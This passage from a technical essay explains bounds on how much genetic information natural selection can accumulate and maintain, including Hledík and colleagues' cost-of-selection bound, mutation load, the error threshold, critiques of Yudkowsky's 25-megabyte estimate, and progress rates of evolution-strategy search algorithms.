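A population needs far fewer surplus offspring to replace 1,000 variants at once than Haldane's calculation implies. The calculation would rule out that many simultaneous replacements because it compares everybody with an ideal individual that has all 1,000 better variants. When each variant is at 50% frequency, average fitness is only about 1/20,000 of that ideal. But no such individual exists, and the standard deviation of fitness among living individuals is only about 30% of the mean.

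### What counts as genetic information

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the definition of genetic information into a formula. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) across many reruns of evolution with selection, and φ(u) across reruns without it, the information is

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u) / φ(u)].

The outcome can be a genotype. If a randomly chosen individual has variant A 50% of the time without selection and 90% of the time with selection, the information is 0.53 bits.

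The outcome can also be a phenotype, a trait of the organism. Suppose 90% of individuals with A are tall, compared with 10% of those without it. Selection then raises the share of tall individuals from 50% to 82%, a gain of only 0.32 bits. This is less than the gain in the genes because chance in development also affects height.

At the broadest level, the outcome is the state of the whole population, described by the frequencies of all its genotypes. Suppose that without selection, half of all reruns end with A fixed and half with A lost, while under selection every rerun keeps A at exactly 50%. A randomly chosen individual has A half the time in both cases, so selection adds no information at the genotype level. It does add information at the population level, because it changes the frequency of A within each population.

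Writing X for the state of the population, G for the genotype and Z for the phenotype, Hledík and colleagues show that

D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z).

Selection can make traits more predictable only through genes, and genotypes more predictable only by changing populations. Any upper limit on population-level information therefore also applies to information at the level of genotypes and traits.

### A bound that grows with population size

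The bound on accumulation follows from the chain rule for this measure. The information in two variables together equals the information in one of them, plus the information in the other once the first is known:

D(U, V) = D(U) + D(V | U).

Hledík and colleagues apply the rule to a population's entire history. Counted forwards, the information in the history is the information at the start plus what selection contributes in each generation. Counted backwards, it is the information in the final state plus the information about the route that led there. The two totals are equal, and the information about the route cannot be negative, so the information gained between start and finish is at most the sum of selection's contributions.

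The contribution of one generation comes from the choice of parents. Producing a new generation of N individuals takes kN draws of a parent, where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. Without selection, a genotype's chance of being drawn is its frequency x. With selection, it is xŵ, where ŵ is its fitness divided by the population mean. The divergence between the two for a single draw is

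C = Σ x ŵ log₂ ŵ,

which Hledík and colleagues use as the cost of selection. The draws are independent, so their divergences add up, and the gain in information per generation is at most

kN × C,

with C averaged over the states the population might be in.

Suppose half of a population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half 0.9. The cost of selection, C, is then 0.0072 bits. With 10,000 individuals, selection can add at most 72 bits in that generation if they reproduce asexually, and 144 if sexually. When selection is weak, C is close to the variance in relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2, so doubling all fitness differences roughly quadruples C.

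C cannot exceed the logarithm of the highest relative fitness in the population, so reproductive capacity limits it. If each pair has n offspring and two survive, no offspring's chance of survival is more than n/2 times the average, so C is at most log₂(n/2). This is Worden's limit, which he applied to an entire species. In the later theory it applies to a single draw, and a sexual population makes 2N draws per generation.

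MacKay's model fits within the new bound. Half of his population has a relative fitness of 2 and the other half 0, so C is exactly one bit. An average of 4,000 bits per generation is therefore possible only if the population has at least 2,000 members.

### Why weak selection gets more for its cost

To see when a population comes close to the bound, Hledík and colleagues follow one beneficial mutation from a single copy until it is fixed or lost. Without selection, its chance of fixation is 1/N. If selection raises the chance to P, the information gained is

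P log₂(NP) + (1 − P) log₂ [N(1 − P)/(N − 1)].

The table applies this to an asexual population of 100. All rows except the last use standard approximations for the chance of fixation and the total cost.

| Advantage of the mutation | Chance of fixation | Information gained, in bits | Total cost, in bits | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.0089 | 0.000093 | 95 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.081 | 0.0010 | 77 |
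| 10% | 18% | 0.53 | 0.012 | 43 |
| Only carriers reproduce | 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

As selection gets even weaker, the last column approaches 100, the population size. Drift would fix or lose the mutation even without selection, and weak selection only shifts the odds between these two outcomes.

Strong selection affects how fast a mutation spreads as well as whether it becomes fixed. When only carriers reproduce, the mutation spreads from one individual to the whole population in a single generation, which would almost never happen by drift. Selection determines all 100 draws of a parent, each worth 6.6 bits. The result is one fixed variant, which is also worth 6.6 bits, so the other 99 draws only made fixation faster.

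A breeder could reduce this cost by relaxing selection as the variant becomes common and is unlikely to be lost. Hledík and colleagues calculate that the best such schedule has a considerably lower cost than constant selection with the same chance of fixation, though still no lower than the bound.

This also explains why the earlier limits were lower by a factor of about N. Kimura and Worden derived their limits for populations without drift, where only selection changes a variant's frequency and so must produce its entire rise from rare to common. In a finite population, drift causes most of the change in frequency. The lower limits remain correct for very strong selection.

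Weak selection gains more information per unit of cost than strong selection, but less per mutation. In the table, a mutation with a 1% advantage gains about 1/60 as much information as one with a 10% advantage. Weak selection therefore accumulates a lot of information only if it acts on very many genes at once. This is plausible, because genetic studies of human traits often find many genes with small effects.

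### Six hundred million bits in a million generations

Hledík and colleagues illustrate the bound with numbers roughly like those for humans. With an effective population size of 10,000, two selected parents per child and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, selection can add at most

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

Over a million generations, this amounts to 600 million bits, or 10% of what three billion DNA letters can hold at two bits each. If the cost itself set the limit, as in the older theories, the total would be 30,000 bits.

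The cost looks modest. By their formula for weak selection, it corresponds to a variance in relative fitness of about 0.042, or a standard deviation of about 20%. (The paper prints a variance of 0.018, which does not fit the formula.)

They nevertheless consider it unlikely that so much information accumulated. Some of the selection was probably strong, and therefore less efficient at adding information. Its direction may also have changed, so that later generations undid earlier adaptations. Selection for thick fur during a cold period and then thin fur during a warm one requires differences in survival or reproduction both times, but may leave the population with the same fur it had at the start.

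The selection that uses the least fitness variation per bit is also slow, because the supply of mutations limits it. In simulations of a single gene, information accumulated over about 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate per copy. If copying errors affect each letter about once in 100 million generations, which is close to the human rate, that period is 100 times as long as the million generations in the example. Drift alone would replace only about 1% of the letters in a million generations, and weak selection can do little more than influence which replacements succeed.

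### A bound based on progress

Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig's 2010 fitness flux theorem leads to another ceiling. Fitness flux is the rate at which changes in a population's genetic make-up raise its fitness. The information gained per generation is at most 2N times the expected flux, where N is the population size. If changes in gene frequencies raise fitness by 0.0001 per generation in a population of 10,000, the ceiling is two bits.

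Neither bound is always lower. When selection has just begun to act on a population shaped only by mutation and drift, the flux is about equal to the variance in fitness, so the flux bound is 2N times the variance. The cost bound for asexual reproduction is lower, at 0.72N times the variance. Later, mutation undoes improvements as fast as selection makes them, and both the flux and the information gained fall to zero. The flux bound is then the lower one, because selection still has to remove harmful mutations, which keeps the variance in fitness and the cost of selection above zero.

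Hledík and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated a single gene for 20,000 generations in a population of 100. With the weakest selection they tried, the cost bound was briefly almost exact near the start. The flux bound was nearly exact at the end, when both it and the actual gain approached zero. The flux theorem assumes that mutation and drift would already be in balance without selection, while the cost bound holds from any starting point.

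### Bits and usefulness

None of these limits measures how much better an organism becomes. By Kimura's measure, fixing a variant that raises fitness by 1% adds 6.6 bits if the variant starts at a frequency of one in 100, and 20 bits if it starts at one in a million.

Each bit adds less fitness as adaptation proceeds, even if every good position contributes equally, as in MacKay's model. Near the random starting point, one bit of selection can improve thousands of positions, because genomes slightly better than average are common. If positions vary independently, one more good position requires log₂[f/(1 − f)] bits, where f is the fraction that are already good. This is 1.6 bits when 75% are good and about 10 bits when 99.9% are. A population that gained information at a constant rate would therefore gain fitness more and more slowly.

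## How much genetic information can be maintained

Selection has to keep removing new copying errors to preserve the genetic information it has already accumulated. The total stops growing once each generation's errors undo as much as selection adds. Yudkowsky's fourth claim was that evolution eventually reaches this limit, which he had estimated in 2007 at about 25 megabytes for the human genome. His calculation was wrong. The amount of information a population can maintain depends mainly on whether it recombines and how strongly selection acts on each position in the genome.

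*Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments* (Guttenberg, 2021) simulated populations of 200 genomes that adapted to one environment for 200 generations and then to an unrelated one for another 200. After the switch, selection no longer preserved the information they held about the first environment, and it decayed roughly exponentially. Mutation caused some of the loss, and selection for the second environment apparently added to it by overwriting some of the same positions. Larger populations lost the information more slowly, because a mutation has to spread through the whole population before the old variant is gone.

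### Mutation load

If a gene mutates to a harmful variant with probability u per generation, and the variant lowers fitness by s, mutation raises the variant's frequency by about u per generation while it is rare. Selection lowers it by s times its current frequency, q. The two balance when

q = u/s,

and the average loss of fitness is then s × q = u. How harmful the variant is makes no difference. With a mutation probability of one in 100,000, a variant that lowers fitness by 10% settles at a frequency of 0.01%, and one that lowers it by 0.1% settles at 1%. In both cases, average fitness falls by one part in 100,000.

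J. B. S. Haldane published this result in 1937, and biologists often summarize it as "one mutation, one death". A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while a mildly harmful one spreads to many carriers before one dies of it.

For the whole genome, let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring. If they occur independently, a fraction e^(−U) of offspring have none. In an asexual population, individuals without harmful mutations can keep their share only if their unmutated offspring exactly replace them. If their fitness is 1 and the population mean is w̄, this requires

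e^(−U) / w̄ = 1.

Mean fitness is therefore e^(−U), and the mutation load, the shortfall from the fitness of a mutation-free individual, is

1 − e^(−U).

The load is 9.5% when U is 0.1, 63% when it is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5. The same formula holds with recombination if each harmful mutation multiplies fitness by a constant factor. In organisms with two copies of each gene, the load is roughly halved if the mutations are fully recessive, because each death from a mutation then removes two copies of it.

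### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen asked in 1971 how long a sequence selection can preserve. In the simplest version of his model, one master sequence of L letters reproduces σ times as fast as all others. Copying changes each letter with probability μ, so about e^(−μL) of the master's copies are perfect. The master persists only if σe^(−μL) is greater than 1, which means that

L < ln(σ)/μ.

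With one error per 1,000 letters and a master sequence that reproduces twice as fast as its competitors, the limit on its length is 693 letters. At 500 letters, the master makes up 21% of the population. At 600 letters it makes up 10%, and at 700 selection can no longer maintain it. If the master reproduced ten times as fast as its competitors, the limit would be 2,303 letters. Making copying ten times as accurate has a larger effect, raising the limit tenfold.

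This creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Accurate copying needs enzymes, but the instructions for making them may be too long for inaccurate copying to preserve.

Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, argues that the sharp threshold results from Eigen's extreme fitness landscape, where one sequence has high fitness and all others have the same low fitness. If each error instead reduces fitness by the same factor, information declines gradually as the mutation rate rises. Each position settles at its own balance between mutation and selection, and a longer genome holds more information.

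By Altenberg's formula, a genome of 10,000 positions holds about 5,600 bits if each position has a good and a bad state, the mutation rate is 1%, and each bad state lowers fitness by 10%. Each position is then in its good state 91% of the time and carries 0.56 bits. At the same mutation rate, Eigen's formula would allow only 69 positions if the master sequence reproduced twice as fast as the others.

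The load remains, however. Mean fitness in this example is about 10⁻⁴⁰ that of a perfect genome. Altenberg treats extinction separately, as depending on whether the average individual leaves at least one offspring. His model assumes an infinite population, in which good variants cannot be lost by chance.

More recent theory also suggests a gradual transition. Palpal-latoc and Vega find that how strongly a population concentrates on a few types depends on

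(variance of the types' growth rates) / (mean mutation rate)².

If the mutation rate doubles, the standard deviation of growth rates must also double to keep the population equally concentrated. In one example with 50 types, the population stayed dispersed when the ratio of this standard deviation to the mutation rate was 1. Several types coexisted in unequal numbers at a ratio of 1,500, and a single type took over at 550,000. The theory leaves out recombination and genetic drift.

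A population can be concentrated without holding information from selection, because mutation can produce some types more often than others. Palpal-latoc and Vega also cite a 2025 model by Crosato, Spinney and Morris in which chance keeps changing which type dominates, so the population is concentrated at every moment but does not reliably preserve any one sequence.

### Drift and Muller's ratchet

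In a finite population, harmful mutations can also reach fixation. For organisms with a single copy of each gene, a mutation that lowers fitness by s becomes fixed

2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

times as often as a neutral one, where N is the effective population size. In a population of 10,000, this is 90% as often for a disadvantage of 0.001%, and 31% as often for 0.01%. For a disadvantage of 0.1%, the ratio is only about four in 100 million. Selection therefore removes harmful mutations effectively when Ns is well above 1, but many escape when it is below 1.

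If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, a position with two states is in the better one a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−2Ns)) of the time. That is 88% when Ns is 1 and 55% when it is 0.1. Alexey Kondrashov pointed out in 1995 that large numbers of such weakly harmful mutations could threaten a population's survival, and asked why we have not "died 100 times over". Hledík and colleagues note that selection cannot remove these mutations but can make each one slightly less common. Many such small shifts can move a trait very far from where it would be without selection.

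Small asexual populations have a further problem. At the balance between mutation and selection, the number of individuals without harmful mutations is

N e^(−U/s).

If each genome acquires 0.1 harmful mutations per generation and each mutation lowers fitness by 2%, about 6,700 individuals in a population of a million carry no harmful mutations, but only seven do in a population of 1,000. Those seven can easily die out by chance. The best remaining individuals then carry one harmful mutation each, and before long chance eliminates them too. Geneticists call this process Muller's ratchet, after Hermann Muller. It resembles a ratchet because a lost group returns only if a mutation happens to reverse the damage.

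With recombination, two parents that each carry a different harmful mutation can have offspring with neither. Even without recombination, the decline can stop. In the virus populations that Silander and colleagues studied, it levelled off as beneficial mutations became more common.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky based his estimate in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* on the premises that selection in mammals supplies about one bit per generation for the whole gene pool, and that "one mutation" means "one death". From the second, he concluded that every meaningful DNA letter needs the same amount of selection, however important it is.

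The error rate in mammals is about one in 100 million letters per generation. A genome with 100 million meaningful letters therefore acquires about one harmful error each generation, which Yudkowsky took to be the most that one bit of selection could remove. At two bits per letter, 100 million letters hold 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

Following the biologist George Williams, he thought that species had reached their limit long ago. In his view, multicellular life reached it in no more than 100 million generations, and evolution has since replaced old complexity with new instead of adding to the total.

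Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his argument. Each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of all children survived, which is one bit of selection per generation. At a mutation probability of 0.1 per position, he expected the population to maintain 10 good positions, but it maintained about 20.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, rewrote the program to run faster and used populations of 1,000 with genomes of 1,000 positions. The number of good positions was proportional to 1/m², where m is the mutation probability, instead of 1/m. With m = 0.005, Yudkowsky's argument implies a limit of about 200 good positions, but the population kept 947. MacKay's formula for the gain from selection with recombination predicts about 940.

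According to the correction published on the LessWrong wiki, one death can remove many mutations because individuals with more harmful mutations are more likely to die. In Dai's run, each child acquired about 4.7 new harmful mutations and half the children died. For the average number of harmful mutations to stay constant, the children that died must have carried about nine more each than the survivors. Haldane's formula gives a load of 99% at this mutation rate, but removing half the children was enough to keep the average constant.

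So the second premise is the one that fails here. Haldane's result holds when each harmful mutation reduces fitness by a constant factor, but not when selection removes the worst half of a recombining population. The one-bit speed limit is not generally valid either, but the simulations exceeded the bound even with only one bit of selection per generation.

The correction also explains why the maximum genome length scales as 1/m², where m is the mutation rate per position, using a square-root rule like the one in MacKay's model. A genome four times as long can carry four times as many harmful mutations, but selection offsets only twice as many new ones, so the mutation rate per position has to be half as high. At one error per 100 million positions, 1/m² is 10¹⁶, about three million times the length of the human genome.

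Another commenter ran the program without recombination. In the original test, the population then maintained about a third as much information as it had with recombination, and the amount scaled with 1/m, as Yudkowsky had expected. His argument was therefore roughly right about how the bound depends on the mutation rate in asexual populations, but mammals reproduce sexually.

Yudkowsky accepted that his calculation had failed, but he did not accept that evolution has no such bound. He noted that the human genome has fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes, which would be surprising if all three billion letters were meaningful. This is weak evidence, since DNA that regulates genes also carries information. But the simulations do not show that real genomes hold more than 25 megabytes, because they are based on perfect selection and genes that mix freely.

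### Storing information thinly

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to Yudkowsky's estimate, pointing out that a genome could in principle preserve far more information with an error-correcting code, in which some positions compensate for errors in others, though he doubted that biology uses one. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), found that spreading information thinly over a long genome can have a similar effect.

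He imagines an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She selects flies for many generations, then releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. The maintainable information is the most that Alice can reliably communicate this way. Bob is allowed only one fly because every individual must carry the instructions for building an organism.

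In Watkins's model, each position has two states and Alice breeds from the half of the flies closest to her target. If the genome is short enough for more than half of all copies to be free of errors, she can make nearly all the flies identical. This works up to a length of

ln(2)/μ positions,

which is Eigen's limit for a master that reproduces twice as fast as the rest. With one error per 1,000 positions, she can send 693 bits.

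With recombination, a much longer genome holds far more, even though selection determines each position only loosely. For a genome of a million positions and the same error rate, Watkins's formulas put each position in Alice's chosen state about 69% of the time. That is worth only 0.1 bits per position, but about 100,000 bits in total. As the genome gets longer still, the total approaches

0.115/μ² bits,

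or 115,000 bits in this example. The population needs to have at least about 1/(4μ) members, here 250.

Without recombination, only on the order of ln(N)/μ bits can be maintained, even if Alice breeds each generation from the single best fly. An asexual population would need on the order of e^(1/μ) members, or about e¹⁰⁰⁰ in this example, to maintain as much information as the sexual one. Watkins also simulated populations of 500 at three mutation rates and found the expected large advantage for sexual reproduction when mutation rates were low.

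Watkins's limit applies to the best possible way of storing information, and he does not know whether such diffuse codes would evolve. Parts of the genome that have to be exactly right would still be subject to Eigen's limit. He suggests that gene regulation might be different, because a very large number of positions could each influence it slightly.

Joel Peck and David Waxman returned to the origin-of-life puzzle in *Is life impossible?* (2010). Hledík and colleagues credit Peck, Waxman and Watkins with showing that populations, particularly those that recombine, can maintain more information than the early limits allowed.

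### The cost per bit

Hledík and colleagues measured how much variation in fitness it takes to maintain information. Their cost of selection is the same as in their bound on accumulation, measured in bits per generation. For a position with two states under strong selection, new harmful mutations appear Nμ times per generation, and removing each one costs about 1/(N ln 2) bits. That makes μ/ln 2 bits per generation to preserve one bit, so each bit of cost maintains

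ln(2)/μ bits.

Under weak selection, the better state is more common than the other by a small margin. Compared with a frequency of 50%, selection raises it by about Ns/2, which is worth N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits. The cost is about Nμs²/(2 ln 2), because most of the time the whole population has the same state and there is nothing to select. Dividing one by the other gives N/μ, or more precisely

N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)]

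bits for each bit of cost. In very large populations this approaches 1/(4μ²), the inverse square that Dai and Watkins found.

The table compares these results for a mutation rate of one in 100 million and, except in the last row, a population of 10,000.

| Conditions | Information maintained | Approximate number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong selection on each position, cost of one bit per generation | ln(2)/μ | 69 million |
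| No recombination, any cost | of order ln(N)/μ | around a billion |
| Weak selection on each position with recombination, cost of one bit per generation | N/μ | 1 trillion |
| The same in a population much larger than 100 million | 1/(4μ²) | 2,500 trillion |

The human genome can hold at most about six billion bits, so its length would be the tighter limit in the last two rows. Strong selection that uses one bit per generation maintains about a third of the 200 million bits that Yudkowsky calculated.

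Hledík and colleagues tested the result for weak selection by simulating a population of 40 with 1,000 freely recombining genes. Each gene had two variants, the better variant added 1% to fitness, and the mutation rate was one in 2,000. The population started with random genomes and evolved for 205,000 generations. It maintained 88 bits with 0.0012 bits of selection per generation, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4% in fitness. At the rate for strong selection, the same amount of selection would have maintained only 1.7 bits.

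Selection barely affected any single gene. On average, the better variant had a frequency of about 67%, compared with 50% without selection, and each gene carried 0.088 bits. Selection maintained about 71,000 bits for each bit of cost, close to the theoretical 74,000.

In simulations with 10,000 genes, weak selection with free recombination again maintained about as much information as if each gene evolved independently. When the cost of selection rose above roughly 0.1 bits per generation, chance associations between genes made selection less efficient. Extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection because it removed useful variation at other genes. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every cost of selection.

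These results are for particular models, and nobody has proved a general upper bound on how much information selection can maintain at a given cost. The bound on accumulation does not provide one, because it limits only the net gain in each generation, which is zero in a population that is merely maintaining its information, however much it holds. Hledík and colleagues do not know whether another form of selection could exceed N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

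### How much of the human genome is functional?

In 2012, the ENCODE project, which catalogues biochemical activity in human DNA, assigned some function to about 80% of the genome. Critics replied that activity does not show that a sequence matters for survival or reproduction. In *An upper limit on the functional fraction of the human genome* (2017), Dan Graur used mutation load to argue that at most about a quarter of the genome can be functional.

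Round numbers illustrate his reasoning. A child inherits two copies of three billion letters, and at one error per 100 million letters it has about 60 new mutations. If 80% of the genome were functional and a tenth of the mutations in that part were harmful, each child would have 4.8 harmful ones. By Haldane's formula, a couple without harmful mutations would need about 240 children for the population to keep its size. The couple would need nine children if 25% of the genome were functional, and between three and four if 10% were.

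Benjamin Galeota-Sprung, Paul Sniegowski and Warren Ewens replied in *Mutational load and the functional fraction of the human genome* (2020) that nobody is free of harmful mutations, so the average person should be compared with the fittest person likely to exist. If each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1%, people in the 80% case carry 480 of them on average, and the standard deviation of fitness is about 22%. The fittest of a billion people, about six standard deviations above the average on a logarithmic scale, would be only 3.7 times as fit as the average, which corresponds to seven or eight surviving children per couple.

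This removes the strict limit but does not show that most of the genome is functional. The result also depends on how harmful the mutations are. If each lowered fitness by 10%, the fittest person would be about 64 times as fit as the average, which is impossible. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues concluded that mutation load probably does not limit the functional fraction much.

A more direct approach is to look for DNA that has changed more slowly than it would without selection. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 8.2% of the human genome is constrained in this way. The Zoonomia project, which compared the genomes of 240 mammal species, reported about 10.7% in 2023. Even the lower figure is about 250 million letters, two and a half times as many meaningful letters as Yudkowsky thought possible.

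The information they hold may still be close to his figure. Many constrained letters carry less than two bits because other letters would work equally well. For example, several DNA sequences can code for the same protein. At an average of 0.8 bits per letter, 250 million letters hold 25 megabytes.

The rest of the genome could hold a similar amount of information without showing clear signs of constraint. If three billion positions each had two possible states and were under selection with Ns = 0.3, the formulas above imply that they would together hold nearly 200 million bits, and maintaining this information would require about 0.0002 bits per generation. These positions would still change about 94% as fast as positions without any selection, so comparisons between species could easily fail to detect the selection. This is only a theoretical possibility, and it would require selection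 to act consistently on a vast number of positions, with enough recombination to keep them from interfering with each other.

Hledík and colleagues suggest measuring the information in traits instead of counting constrained letters. If only one in 1,000 random DNA sequences would make a gene as active as a cell needs, getting the activity right requires about ten bits, whether these are concentrated in a few letters or spread over hundreds. Researchers have already measured the gene activity that random sequences produce in yeast and *E. coli*, which provides the baseline for such a calculation.

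## How search algorithms turn evaluations into improvement

Testing candidates usually takes most of a search algorithm's computing time. An algorithm limited to 1,000 evaluations can run ten rounds of 100 candidates or 100 rounds of ten. On one computer, both searches take about the same time. With 100 computers, which can test a whole round at once, the search with ten rounds finishes in a tenth of the time. Progress per evaluation and progress per round are therefore separate measures of speed, and a change that improves one can worsen the other.

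*Foundations of Real-Valued Evolutionary Algorithms* (Arnold, 2007) describes a search for a coffee blend with a target taste. In each round, experts tasted five blends and picked the best, and the next five were random variations on it. After 11 rounds, or 55 blends, the result tasted the same as the target, although its recipe was very different from what the experts would have mixed.

This method, an evolution strategy, represents a design as a list of d numbers, creates λ candidates by adding a random, normally distributed amount to each number, and continues from the best one.

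### Keeping the best candidate

In most problems, large enough steps overshoot the optimum, though larger steps would always be better if quality rose at a constant slope. The simplest model of overshooting is the sphere, where quality depends only on the distance R between the current design and the optimum.

Let σ be the typical change in each number. A candidate's step has a part that points towards the optimum, σz, where z is a standard normal draw. The step also has a total squared length, which is close to dσ² when d is large. The candidate's squared distance from the optimum is then

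R² − 2Rσz + dσ².

The last term is the cost of moving sideways, and it is nearly the same for every candidate. Selection therefore picks the largest z, whose expected value is c, the expected maximum of λ normal draws. With the step size rescaled to σ* = σd/R, the distance shrinks in one round by a fraction of about

(σ*c − σ*²/2) / d.

The bracket is the normalized progress. It is highest at σ* = c, where it equals

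c²/2.

With ten candidates per round, c is 1.54, so the best normalized progress is 1.18. With 100 candidates, c is 2.51 and the best normalized progress is 3.14, so ten times as many evaluations per round produce about 2.7 times as much progress per round. In 1,000 dimensions, halving the distance takes about 585 rounds of ten candidates (5,900 evaluations) or 220 rounds of 100 (22,000 evaluations).

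Since c grows roughly as √(2 ln λ), c²/2 grows roughly as ln λ. A search with more candidates finds a better direction and can take longer steps, and the two effects multiply. This derivation also gives Yudkowsky's logarithm, but without assuming an exponential tail.

On a single computer, testing one candidate at a time and keeping it only if it improves on the current design works even better. According to Arnold, the best normalized progress with this method is 0.202 per evaluation. A search that tests several candidates and always moves to the best of them achieves at most 0.135, which it reaches with five candidates. At the 0.202 rate, halving the distance to the optimum in 1,000 dimensions takes about 3,400 evaluations.

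The chance that such a candidate is an improvement is 1 − Φ(σ*/2), the same formula as in Fisher's geometric model. Mutations in that model keep their size, but an evolution strategy can shorten its steps as it approaches the optimum. Ingo Rechenberg's 1973 rule increases the step size if more than a fifth of candidates succeed and reduces it if fewer do. This keeps σ* roughly constant, so each round removes the same fraction of the remaining distance, and the logarithm of the distance falls linearly with the number of rounds. Yudkowsky's assumption of an equally rich neighbourhood nearly holds here, as it does in few other cases, although the absolute gain per round shrinks with the remaining distance.

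The sphere is a favourable case. Akimoto, Auger and Hansen (2016) note in *Quality Gain Analysis of the Weighted Recombination Evolution Strategy* that a single-parent strategy of this kind cannot approach the optimum faster on any other function with a unique optimum than on the sphere with ideal step sizes. If quality falls much more steeply in some directions than in others, the steps have to be short enough for the steepest direction, so progress in the others is very slow. More advanced strategies learn from past successes which directions to vary most.

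### Averaging several good candidates

Picking a single winner discards most of what a round has found out. Suppose the search moves to the average of the μ best candidates instead. The selected steps all tend to point somewhat towards the optimum, while their sideways parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. Averaging divides the sideways cost by μ, so normalized progress becomes

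σ*c − σ*²/(2μ),

where c is now the average z of the selected candidates. The maximum is μc²/2. If the search keeps a fixed share of its candidates, c barely changes with λ, and progress rises in proportion to λ.

The best share to select is 27%. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* gives the same figure for breeding with a fixed number of individuals, because both calculations maximize the share selected times the square of the selection intensity. At 27%, progress is about 0.2 per candidate, as good as testing candidates one at a time, but the search can test them in parallel.

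Ranking the candidates helps further. Arnold describes a scheme that weights each candidate by the score expected for its rank. The worse half get negative weights, so the search also moves away from bad candidates. This makes the search up to 2.5 times as fast without additional evaluations.

The linear return does not continue indefinitely. As the steps get longer, differences in their total length become important, and some candidates score well only because their steps happened to be short. Omeradzic and Beyer (2024), in *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (µ/µI, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes*, give an approximation for large populations that includes this effect:

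cσ*/√(1 + σ*²/(2d)) − σ*²/(2μ).

At a fixed share, the maximum of this expression levels off at c√(2d). The return starts to fall once μ is comparable to √d, which can happen long before λ reaches the number of dimensions.

A search can postpone this by testing short steps and then moving further in the averaged direction. In the limit of very short test steps, only direction affects the ranking. If the search then moves the best possible distance, simple geometry shows that each round divides R by

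√(1 + μc²/d).

Progress now grows almost linearly with λ until λ is comparable to d, and logarithmically after that. Akimoto and colleagues analyze progress with such a multiplier and prove that their approximate formula becomes exact as the multiplier grows.

The table applies these formulas to a sphere with 1,000 dimensions. It shows how much of the remaining distance one round removes.

| Candidates per round | Keep only the best | Average the best 27% | Average the best 27%, short tests and a long move |
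|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 0.31% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.53% | 3.7% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.74% | 4.9% | 55% |

(With ten candidates, the search averages the best three.)

These are the best possible values, but an actual algorithm has to find its step size as it runs. Omeradzic and Beyer ran four versions of an evolution strategy on a sphere with 100 dimensions. All four averaged the best 100 of 200 candidates and differed only in how they adjusted the step size. Normalized progress ranged from 0.7 to 3.5, a fivefold difference for the same number of evaluations. In Yudkowsky's terms, the optimizers differed only in efficiency, since they had the same resources and landscape.

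### How much a choice can tell the search

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, derive a limit on any search that only compares candidates. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so n comparisons can lead to at most 2ⁿ different answers. The search needs a different answer for each place the optimum could be.

Suppose a design consists of 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and the search has to find each to within a thousandth. There are about 1,000¹⁰⁰ distinguishable answers, so the search needs roughly 1,000 bits of information. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so it also needs at least roughly 1,000 comparisons. For a design with d numbers, halving the error in all of them takes d more bits with any algorithm.

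If all the search learns from a round is which of λ candidates was best, the round has λ possible outcomes and yields at most

log₂ λ bits.

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 doubles this limit, so it can at best halve the number of rounds. Increasing it from 10 to a million can at best cut the number of rounds by a factor of six. Worden's limit for natural selection has the same logarithmic form.

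Progress on the sphere can also be measured in bits. The share of all designs that lie within a distance R of the optimum is proportional to R^d, so normalized progress of φ equals φ/ln 2 bits, whatever the number of dimensions. Keeping the best of ten candidates gains 1.7 bits per round out of a possible 3.3, and keeping the best of 1,000 gains 7.6 out of 10. A simple evolution strategy with well-chosen steps therefore comes fairly close to the limit for searches that keep a single winner. It can do much better only by using more of the information from the evaluations.

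There are 120 ways to choose three candidates out of ten, so the choice carries at most 6.9 bits of information. There are 3.6 million ways to rank all ten, so a full ranking carries at most 21.8 bits. For 100 candidates, the maximum is 6.6 bits for naming the winner, about 81 for naming the best 27, and 525 for a full ranking. Algorithms that average the best candidates or weight them by rank can therefore use information that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is the limit when only the winner is named.

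But on a simple landscape, many of these outcomes can never occur. Teytaud and Fournier (2008) use this to tighten the limit in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*. If 100 candidates are scattered over a plane and quality depends on distance from an optimum, as on the sphere function, the best ones always lie inside some circle. A circle can separate 100 points in at most about a million ways, out of 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable groups, so the choice provides no more than 20 bits. In d dimensions, selection provides at most about (d + 1) log₂ λ bits per round, and even a full ranking provides at most 2d log₂ λ on the sphere function. Once λ is well above d, the speed-up is therefore logarithmic in λ for every method that relies on comparisons.

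Below that size, the speed-up can be linear. Teytaud and Fournier give an algorithm that tests two points in each dimension, one on either side of the current design. Comparing the two shows which half contains the optimum, so with d dimensions, one round of 2d evaluations halves the error in all of them. After ten rounds the error is about a thousandth of what it was, whether there are ten dimensions or 10,000. They suggest that it may be reasonable to use a number of processors proportional to the number of dimensions.

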